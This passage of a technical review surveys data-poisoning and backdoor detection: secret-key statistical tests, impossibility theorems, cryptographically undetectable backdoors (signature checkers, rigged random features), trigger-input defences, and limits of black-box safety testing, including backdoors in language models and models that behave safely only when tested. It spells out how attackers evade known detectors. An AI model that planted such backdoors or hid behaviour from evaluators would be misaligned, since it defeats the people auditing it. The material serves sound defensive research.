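Cheng and colleagues start with a public test that fails badly, the Mann–Whitney test, which sorts two samples into one list and checks whether the values from one tend to rank higher. They drew a million values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and another million that were all either −15 or 15. The test gave a p-value of 0.99. Half of the false values rank below nearly all the honest ones and half rank above, so they cancel, much as the 16 upward and 16 downward flips did. The 0.99 comes from a single draw and is partly luck. In repeated draws, a test at the 5% level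 would flag the false sample about one time in nine, however large the samples. It would flag an attacker who used exactly as many values of −15 as of 15 less often.

As a defence, the auditor draws a secret random polynomial $R$ and runs the Mann–Whitney test on $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ instead of the original values $a$ and $b$. The attacker can't prepare for $R$ because the auditor draws it only after the attack is planned. If $R(x)=x^2$, for example, −15 and 15 both become 225, which is larger than nearly every squared honest value, so the test rejects.

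Because one polynomial might miss the attack, the auditor uses several and combines their p-values $p_1,\dots,p_\ell$ by Stouffer's method:

$$Z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}\Phi^{-1}(p_i).$$

Nine p-values of 0.2 give $Z=-2.5$ and a combined p-value of about 0.006. (Cheng and colleagues' appendix divides by $\ell$, but the result follows a standard normal distribution only with $\sqrt{\ell}$.)

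Cheng and colleagues simulated honest data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned data that took only the values $-q$ and $q$, with $q$ set to 3, 2, 1 or 0.5. Each simulation compared two samples of 50 values, transformed by nine random polynomials of degree 2 to 4 with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. They ran 1,000 simulations comparing honest with poisoned data for each $q$, and the same number in which both samples were honest. They also ran the test on untransformed data to show what happens without a key.

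The combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned data, and the honest data appeared largely unaffected. Cheng and colleagues present these results as curves of sorted p-values and don't give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

That omission matters because Stouffer's method assumes independent tests, as the paper acknowledges, and all nine tests here use the same 100 values. If each pair of the nine terms in the sum had a correlation of 0.5, a nominal 5% test would flag about 23% of honest datasets. The auditor could correct this by recomputing $Z$ on random permutations of the pooled data, as the aggregated kernel tests do.

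A very large $q$ also causes what Cheng and colleagues call saturation. A polynomial of odd degree then maps $-q$ and $q$ to opposite extremes, so the false values still cancel, while one of even degree maps both to the same side, so the test always detects them. A single key therefore gives either a very high or a very low p-value. With coefficients drawn as in the simulations, about 77% of the polynomials have an even degree, so nine keys will almost certainly include at least one that detects the false values. A family with mostly odd degrees would give much less protection, and Cheng and colleagues warn that users must choose the functions carefully.

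All of these experiments used single numbers, without labels or a trained classifier. Applying the polynomials to binary labels would not help the auditor, because any function of a 0-or-1 label takes at most two values and gives no new information. In a label-average test, the secret has to be in how the auditor groups the inputs.

### Secret cells and secret kernels

Cheng and colleagues did not test secret partitions or kernels, so we can only infer whether secrecy helps. A secret partition should help against changes that cancel over a large area. An attacker who knows the cells can put the upward flips at one end of a cell and the downward flips at the other. If the auditor draws new boundaries at random, some will probably separate the two groups.

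Trying more partitions raises the threshold for detection. Ten secret splits of each of 20 cells into halves make 400 comparisons, which puts the Bonferroni threshold at 3.84. The halves in the example scored just under 3.8, so even a split that separated the flips perfectly would miss the attack about half the time. A permutation test would allow a lower threshold because the splits overlap.

An attacker can also place each opposite flip next to the one it is meant to hide, so that a cell boundary is unlikely to fall between them. This requires honest labels of both kinds close together, which exist mainly where classes overlap. In the two-radius example, all 12 labels in the pocket were originally 0, so there were no honest 1s nearby to flip to cancel the nine changes. Secret cells would therefore leave the attacker fewer places to hide changes. They would not help against attacks that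 use correct labels or against a contaminated reference set, and would help little against changes spread evenly over the whole dataset.

Keeping the bandwidth secret would probably help the auditor less, because only a few bandwidths match plausible pocket sizes and an attacker can plan for all of them. There are more encoders to choose from, but the auditor needs one that groups the images well, and the attacker can try the same public encoders.

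Secrecy also becomes less effective if the attacker can see the results. The closest theory concerns linear sketches, which reduce a long list of numbers to a few weighted sums, such as a table of cell counts. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) studies CountSketch, a linear sketch that assigns items to cells at random, gives each item a random sign, records the signed total in each cell and repeats this $\ell$ times with new assignments. If the inputs don't depend on earlier answers, the estimates stay accurate for a number of inputs that grows exponentially with $\ell$. But an attacker who sees the answers needs only on the order of $\ell^2$ inputs to construct an input whose totals are badly biased.

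Cohen and Stemmer (2026) show in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* that about $k^2$ adaptive queries, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough to force frequent errors from any fixed, hidden sketch of $k$ sums used to estimate a vector's length. This holds even if the responder has unlimited computing power, knows the attack and changes the answering rule after every query. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) extends attacks of this kind to sketches of whole numbers, which are closer to label counts, but its bound is a less specific polynomial.

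These theorems don't apply directly to a poisoning audit, where a query would be a whole dataset and the answer a pass or a fail. A supplier who submits two datasets a year learns very little about the cells, but an attacker can learn much more from a system that retrains continually on public input. Cheng and colleagues make the same point about their keys, warning that an attacker who can alternate between adding data and testing the classifier may be able to tell which samples it accepted.

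The simplest remedy is to draw a new key for every audit. Nothing the attacker has learned about the old cells then applies to the new ones, but each submission also gets a new chance of passing. If a new partition catches a particular poisoned dataset 80% of the time, an attacker allowed five submissions has a 67% chance of passing at least once. Repeated audits also raise the chance of a false alarm. At a false positive rate of 5% per audit, about 40% of honest datasets would fail at least one of ten audits. The auditor therefore has to limit resubmissions and investigate a failure before drawing another key.

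## What theory says can and cannot be detected

Every test described so far misses some attacks. Several theorems limit what a better test could detect, while others guarantee detection. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the attacker and about what the auditor knows. Numbers without a named source are calculations.

### Four detectors and one measure of error

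Pichler and colleagues treat detection as a guessing game. A fair coin decides whether the $N$ training examples are clean or poisoned. Clean examples all come from a distribution $P_0$. In a poisoned set, each example comes from $P_0$ with probability $1-\gamma$ and from the attacker's distribution $P_b$ with probability $\gamma$. An example includes its label, so the attacker can change inputs, labels or both. The detector's risk is the probability that it guesses the coin wrongly:

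$$R = \tfrac12\Pr[\text{flags}\mid\text{clean}] + \tfrac12\Pr[\text{passes}\mid\text{poisoned}].$$

They distinguish four types of detector by what each can see:

- **Type 0** has the trained model and some clean examples, like a customer who has downloaded a classifier.
- **Type 1** has the training set and some clean examples. The label-average test with a clean reference set is of this type.
- **Type 2** has the training set and knows $P_0$ exactly, so it knows the clean expectation in every cell.
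- **Type 3** also knows $P_b$.

Each type of detector can do at least as well as the one before it, so anything impossible for Type 2 is also impossible for Types 0 and 1. The best Type 3 detector compares the probability of the data under $P_0$ with their probability under the poisoned mixture. Even this detector does badly when there is too little poison. If the expected number of poisoned examples, $\gamma N$, is 0.2, its risk is at least 0.4.

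The definition of risk also explains why Pichler and colleagues object to papers that test a defence only on backdoored models. Such tests don't measure the false positive rate, which is needed to calculate the risk. A detector that flags every model catches all the backdoored ones, but its risk is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. A detector that catches 95% of backdoored models could have a risk anywhere from 0.025, if it never flags a clean model, to 0.525, if it always does.

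### Why no detector can catch every attack

If $P_b$ were identical to $P_0$, there would be nothing to detect. Pichler and colleagues therefore allow only attacks that differ greatly from clean data, meaning that the total variation distance (TV) between $P_b$ and $P_0$ is at least $1-\beta$ for a small positive number $\beta$. TV is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

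Even so, they prove that if an example can take infinitely many values, no detector of Type 0, 1 or 2 can guarantee a risk below 0.5. For every such detector, there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. Suppose instead that an example can take only $A$ values, and write $\ell$ for $\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}$. A detector that guarantees a risk of at most $\alpha$ then needs a training set of size

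$$N \ge \sqrt{\ell\,(\beta A-1)+\frac{\ell^2}{4}}-\frac{\ell}{2}.$$

The proof resembles the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. Suppose clean data are spread evenly over a trillion possible examples. The attacker secretly picks a billion of them at random and draws all the poison from that list. To anyone without the list, each poisoned example looks like a clean one. Only repeats can reveal the poison, because examples from the list recur slightly more often than they would in clean data. Repeats are rare until the number of draws approaches the square root of a billion, about 32,000. With $\beta=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the formula requires about 40,000 training examples.

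Images have far more possible values. For the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, Pichler and colleagues calculate that a detector would need at least $10^{942}$ training examples for MNIST and $10^{3697}$ for CIFAR-10. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, the minimum is about 59. More clean reference data would not help, because the bound already applies to a detector that knows $P_0$ exactly.

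Keeping the cells or kernels secret can help only against attackers more limited than the one in the proof. That attacker picks the list at random, without looking at the detector, and such a list defeats any detector on average.

However, the proof uses an unusual backdoor attack that only makes some examples more common than they would be in clean data. Every poisoned example could have appeared in clean data with the same label, so a classifier need not learn any hidden rule from them. The theorem requires $P_b$ to be far from $P_0$, but it does not require the poison to produce a working backdoor. Detecting only working backdoors might be easier.

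Pichler and colleagues also show that a Type 1 detector with enough clean examples can do almost as well as one that knows the attack, if we assume the possible attacks are restricted enough that a detector can learn to recognise foreign data from clean examples.

### A working attack on a simple detector

To show how an effective backdoor can evade a known test, Pichler and colleagues use points with two coordinates. Points labelled 1 cluster around $(1,1)$ and points labelled −1 around $(-1,-1)$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The detector chooses a direction, represented by a vector $v$ of length 1, and computes

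$$f = y\,(v\cdot z)$$

for each point $z$ with label $y$. On clean data, $f$ follows a normal distribution whose mean $\mu$ is the sum of the two components of $v$. The detector uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a whole observed distribution with the expected one.

The attacker knows $v$. For each poisoned point, the attacker reverses the label and moves the point so that $f$ becomes $2\mu-f$. This reflects the normal distribution of $f$ about its mean, which leaves the distribution unchanged. The attacker also moves the point two units at right angles to $v$, which doesn't affect $f$ but changes the boundary that a classifier learns. In the published example, $v$ is $(0.981, 0.196)$, $\mu$ is 1.177 and about half of the 150 points are poisoned. The test gave a p-value of 0.24 on one random draw. Over many draws, it would flag poisoned datasets only as often as clean ones,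 because $f$ has the same distribution in both.

This detector combines the input and the label into one number, whereas a label-average test averages labels within cells of similar inputs. The same attack also defeats a label-average test whose cells depend only on $u=v\cdot z$, the position along $v$. In clean data, points with label $y$ have values of $u$ centred on $\mu y$. The attack changes $(u,y)$ to $(u-2\mu y,\,-y)$, so a poisoned point with new label $y'=-y$ has a value of $u$ centred on $\mu y'$, as a clean point would. If the two labels are equally common, no cell average changes. For example, 0.9% of labels in the cell where $u$ is negative are 1 both before and after the attack.

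The attack is easy to detect with cells that depend on the direction perpendicular to $v$. Suppose the auditor splits the points into two halves by their position along that direction. In the half where clean points mostly have the label −1, the attack raises the share of 1s from 5.8% to about 53%. If that half has 75 points and the auditor knows the expected share for clean data, $z$ is about 17.

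An attacker who knew the auditor would use these cells could aim the same attack at them instead. The construction also extends to more coordinates. If the auditor's cells depend on fewer directions than the data have coordinates, the attacker can reflect the points along every direction the auditor checks and hide the trigger in another. The auditor could divide every coordinate, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and splitting each into two ranges would give $2^{3072}$ cells.

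### Reducing the data to 40 symbols

The auditor can avoid such enormous numbers by ignoring most of the information in each image. The label-average test reduces each image to its cell and its label. With 20 cells and binary labels, there are only $20\times2=40$ such pairs, so the data become 8,000 draws from an alphabet of 40 symbols. If cell $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of clean inputs and has a clean expectation of $m_k$, its two symbols have probabilities $w_km_k$ and $w_k(1-m_k)$.

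The birthday argument no longer prevents detection, because the attacker's secret list would have to contain 0.1% of the 40 symbols, which is less than one symbol. With $\beta=0.5$ the list could contain 20 symbols, but the lower bound for $\alpha=0.1$ would still be only about five training examples.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible if the alphabet is small enough. Their detector knows $P_0$, computes the total variation distance between the observed and expected frequencies of the symbols, and flags the data if this distance exceeds a threshold. Write $D=\gamma(1-\beta)$ for the smallest distance between clean and poisoned frequencies that the auditor wants to detect. With an alphabet of $A$ symbols, the detector's risk is at most $\alpha$ once the number of examples satisfies

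$$N > \frac{A^2}{2D^2}\,\ln\frac{2A}{\alpha}.$$

If the cells keep their expected sizes, this distance is a weighted sum of the gaps in the cell label averages. Each cell contributes $|w_ka_k-w_km_k|$ for label 1 and the same amount for label 0. Halving the total gives

$$\mathrm{TV}=\sum_k w_k|a_k-m_k|.$$

The theorem's detector is therefore a label-average test that combines the cells in another way. Its guarantee is weak, requiring about $5{,}350/D^2$ labels for 40 symbols and $\alpha=0.1$. If the attack moves every cell average by ten percentage points, $D$ is 0.1 and the guarantee requires 535,000 labels. In practice 8,000 would be plenty, because in cells with a clean expectation of 0.10 each gap would be 6.7 standard errors.

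In the earlier attack on one cell, the 24 flips give $D=0.003$, and the guarantee would require about 594 million labels. But the largest $z$ detects that attack about 84% of the time with 8,000 labels. The distance is poorly suited to detecting this attack because it adds up the random gaps in all 20 cells. If every cell has a clean expectation of 0.10, those gaps alone give a distance of about 0.012, four times the attack's contribution.

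Reducing the data to 40 symbols removes any difference within a cell. Both theorems now apply to the distance between the distributions of symbols. Grouping examples can never increase the distance between two distributions, and can reduce it from 1 to 0. Suppose an attacker pastes a yellow square onto genuine speed-limit signs and the encoder keeps them in the same cell. An image with the square never occurs in clean data, so the distance between the image distributions is 1. The cells and labels are unchanged, so the distance between the symbol distributions is 0. Label flips that cancel out within a cell also leave the symbol distribution unchanged.

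The auditor has in effect assumed that the attack changes how often some symbol occurs. This is the kind of assumption about the attacker that Pichler and colleagues say a detector needs. With smaller cells, fewer changes would be invisible, but the test would have less power, as already described.

### A guarantee for attacks that work

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that poisoning that works must leave a detectable difference, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. This seems to contradict the impossibility theorem.

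The auditor has a clean copy of the dataset and the suspect version, and trains a model on each. For each possible label of a test input, the auditor computes a conformal p-value from each model. A label's p-value is the share of examples that fit their own labels at least as badly as the test input fits that label. The auditor takes the smaller of the two p-values for each label, and then the largest of these over all labels. A small result means that the two models have no plausible label in common.

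Suppose the test input is a stop sign with a yellow square:

| Label | Model trained on the clean copy | Model trained on the suspect data | Smaller p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.01 |

The largest value in the last column is 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the test flags the input. For an ordinary stop sign, "stop" would be plausible under both models, so the test would pass it.

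The guarantee depends on Esfandiari and colleagues' definition of an effective attack. On a triggered input, the target class must be implausible under the model trained on clean data and the only plausible label under the model trained on the suspect data. The two models then have no plausible label in common, which is the condition the test checks for. The clean examples must also be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information.

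This is compatible with the impossibility theorem for two reasons. First, the attack in that theorem makes some ordinary examples more common and doesn't have to change the answer on any input, so it may not count as effective here. Second, the test examines triggered inputs, which Pichler and colleagues don't give to a detector that judges a whole dataset or model. On clean inputs, the two models would usually agree, so the test would find little.

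The test also makes the strong assumption that the auditor has a clean copy of the same dataset. The formal definition of an attack covers changes to existing examples, and an auditor with both versions could find such changes by comparing the files. The test would be more useful for a dataset that had grown since a trusted early version, but the definition excludes attacks that only add examples.

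The theorem limits missed attacks, and Esfandiari and colleagues measure false alarms by experiment. Against Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that succeeded 35% of the time, the test missed 9% of poisoned inputs and flagged 3% of clean ones. In another experiment, it flagged 9.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images even when both training sets were clean. A flagged input therefore doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data, because the trigger may have made the image hard for either model to recognise.

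### Backdoors protected by cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who trains the whole model for a customer. They ask whether a detector could find the backdoor in an amount of time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Their results depend on cryptographic assumptions that certain problems take much longer than that to solve.

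One construction can add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker that treats part of each input as a possible signature and changes the classifier's output if the signature is valid. For example, when a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier, an applicant can get approved by changing the last digits of the requested amount as the attacker instructs.

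This construction requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. An auditor who averages the classifier's answers on clean inputs will get the same averages from both, whatever the partition or kernel. But the guarantee covers only black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only the classifier's answers. Someone who reads its code or weights might notice the signature checker but still couldn't produce a valid signature.

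Their other construction withstands an auditor who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a way of approximating a kernel. The method draws random vectors $g_i$ from a standard normal distribution and random numbers $b_i$ between 0 and 1, and computes $m$ features for each input:

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

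Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency. Two inputs that are close together have similar values on most of the waves, and multiplying their features recovers the Gaussian kernel:

$$\frac{2}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')\approx e^{-2\pi^2\|x-x'\|^2}.$$

The classifier gives each feature a trained weight $w_i$ and answers according to the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

The attacker trains this classifier honestly on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers. The attacker chooses a secret vector $s$ and draws the $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $s$ to any input then shifts every cosine by half a period, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the classifier's answer. If Continuous Learning With Errors is a hard problem, no efficient auditor can tell these $g_i$ from honestly drawn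 ones. That problem is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary high-dimensional lattices, whose difficulty cryptographers rely on for codes meant to resist quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a backdoor for a simple network with random ReLU features, based on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few variables.

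Neither of the report's two checks would find the random-feature backdoor. The backdoor leaves the training labels unaltered, so their averages are normal in every cell. The approximate kernel disagrees with the exact Gaussian kernel on inputs $x$ and $x+s$, giving a similarity of about −1, while the exact kernel is never negative. But an auditor would have to know $s$ to choose that pair, and finding $s$ is as hard as detecting the backdoor.

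The limit here is computing power, since a detector with unlimited time could search for $s$. Pichler and colleagues' theorem applies even to such a detector. With the random-feature backdoor, anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one version from the other to find $s$ and use it on other inputs. The signature construction doesn't have this practical weakness, because seeing signed inputs doesn't help anyone sign a new one.

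Goldwasser and colleagues present the random-feature result as a proof of concept. They show that the signature backdoor can survive the further training that most neural networks receive, but they do not show this for the random-feature backdoor. The random-feature result also does not show that poisoned training data can be equally hard to detect. They expect that backdoors planted this way would probably leave detectable traces.

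A customer can defend against the backdoor without detecting it. The customer can supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the provider used them in the agreed training procedure, but producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The customer can also average the answers over noisy copies of each input, much like the remedy for WaNet. This works if the backdoor changes the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change.

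### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise an input that activates it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original classifier $f$ from a given class of functions.
2. The game draws the trigger $x^*$ at random from that distribution.
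3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ at $x^*$, but may differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole classifier and run it on more random inputs. In this game, a trigger is a single complete input rather than a pattern such as a yellow square. The trigger is drawn at random because an attacker who could choose everything, including the trigger, could make the two cases look identical. For example, the original might give an unusual answer at one input, and the backdoored version might give that answer at a different input instead. The defender then could not tell which version was the original.

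With unlimited computing time, the defender's chance of success depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility defined as the largest number of points to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. The best achievable error is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the VC dimension, up to the 50% error of guessing. In the proof, the defender uses the suspect classifier to label a sample of fewer than about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, so the sample probably contains none on which the attacker changed the answer. The defender learns a new function from the sample, uses it to predict the answer at the given input, and repeats this with fresh samples. If most of the predictions contradict the suspect classifier, the defender rejects the input.

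With a VC dimension of 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the constants in Christiano and colleagues' proof sketch give an error of at most about 1.5%. Large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee covers only backdoors that change a much smaller share of answers. Like the kernel check, this defense compares an answer with a prediction from other data, but it uses the suspect classifier's own answers on other inputs and needs no trusted labels.

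Detection also depends on computing time. A class has an efficient defence whenever it can be learned efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the much larger class of all reasonably small logical circuits, assuming that one-way functions and a form of program obfuscation exist. The attacker changes the circuit's answer at one input, then scrambles the circuit so that no efficient defender can detect the change.

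Decision trees have a much faster defence. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives the answer at the leaf it reaches. Its leaves therefore partition the inputs into cells, each with a single answer. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf reached after $d$ different tests contains a share $2^{-d}$ of them. The defender counts the tests and rejects the input if there are too many.

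To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $d$ in the original tree and $d^*$ in the backdoored one. All inputs that belong to both leaves get different answers from the two trees. These inputs make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of the total, because at most $d+d^*$ bits determine whether an input belongs to both. The attacker may change at most a share $\varepsilon$ of answers, so

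$$2^{-(d+d^*)}\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d+d^*\ge\log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

The trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees, and its leaf in the original tree is unlikely to be deep. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most $1{,}000\times2^{-20}$, or about 0.1%. If the trigger's original leaf is shallower than that, its leaf in the backdoored tree must be at depth 21 or more. A defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 20 or more therefore rejects a random input at most about 0.1% of the time and accepts a trigger at most about 0.1% of the time.

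Like the label-average test, this defence uses a partition, but it is based on the size of a cell instead of its average label. The cells come from the classifier's own structure, so the auditor doesn't have to guess where the attacker made the change. The guarantee assumes uniformly random inputs and a random trigger, but a real attacker picks a convenient trigger. Real inputs are also far from uniform, so an uncompromised tree could send many ordinary inputs to deep leaves.

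### What rare triggers hide, and what poisoning reveals

Two papers cover other situations. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, asks how well testers who see only a model's answers can estimate the harm it will do in use. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether poisoned labels can plant a rule that defenders cannot work out. The table compares their threat models with those of the earlier results.

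| Result | What the attacker controls | What the defender has | What the defender must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training examples | The model or training set, and clean data | Decide whether there is poison |
| Esfandiari and colleagues | Changes to existing training examples | A clean copy, the suspect data and inputs to test | Flag triggered inputs |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The finished model | The model's answers | Decide whether there is a backdoor |
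| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The random numbers used in training | The weights and training data | Decide whether there is a backdoor |
| Christiano and colleagues | The finished model, but not the trigger | The whole model and one input | Decide whether the input is the trigger |
| Srivastava | A hidden condition that is rare in tests | The model's answers | Estimate the average harm in use |
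| Kaneko | The labels of poisoned examples | The weights and labelled examples of triggers | Reconstruct the trigger rule |

In Srivastava's setting, a model behaves safely unless an input meets a hidden condition. A share of at most $\varepsilon$ of test inputs meets it, but a larger share $\delta$ does so in use. If testers draw $m$ random test inputs, there are models for which their estimate of the average harm has an expected error of at least

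$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is how much more harm the model does when the condition holds. Suppose the model always fails under the condition and never otherwise, so that $L$ is 1. If one test input in 100,000 meets the condition, compared with one in ten in use, then after 10,000 tests the expected error in the failure rate is still at least 2.3 percentage points. The testers would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the condition even once.

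The bound is on average harm, so it becomes tiny if the attacker uses the trigger on only one input in a million, even though that single use may be the whole purpose of the attack. The bound is also much weaker for testers who choose each input based on earlier answers, falling to about two in a million in the same example. To show that such testers can miss a condition that is common in deployment, Srivastava needs a cryptographic assumption, as Goldwasser and colleagues do. The condition must depend on a secret that is available in deployment but not to the testers.

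Kaneko's result is more favourable to defenders. When an attacker plants a trigger rule by labelling training examples according to it, the model learns the rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could repeat the training and get a model that follows the rule equally well. An attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

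Kaneko tested rules that depend on a secret key in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The stop-sign attack fits this model because Gu and colleagues changed the label of every image to which they added a yellow square. Attacks that edit weights directly or tamper with random numbers do not fit it, so the result is compatible with Goldwasser and colleagues' random-feature backdoor. Kaneko also excludes inputs that the attacker has optimised, which many clean-label attacks use.

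The defender's labelled examples must include triggered inputs, and someone who has those already knows there is a backdoor. Kaneko suggests that these inputs could come from an investigation after an incident or from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The result therefore helps an operator who has caught several triggered inputs and wants a filter that will recognise new ones, but not an auditor deciding whether a dataset is clean.
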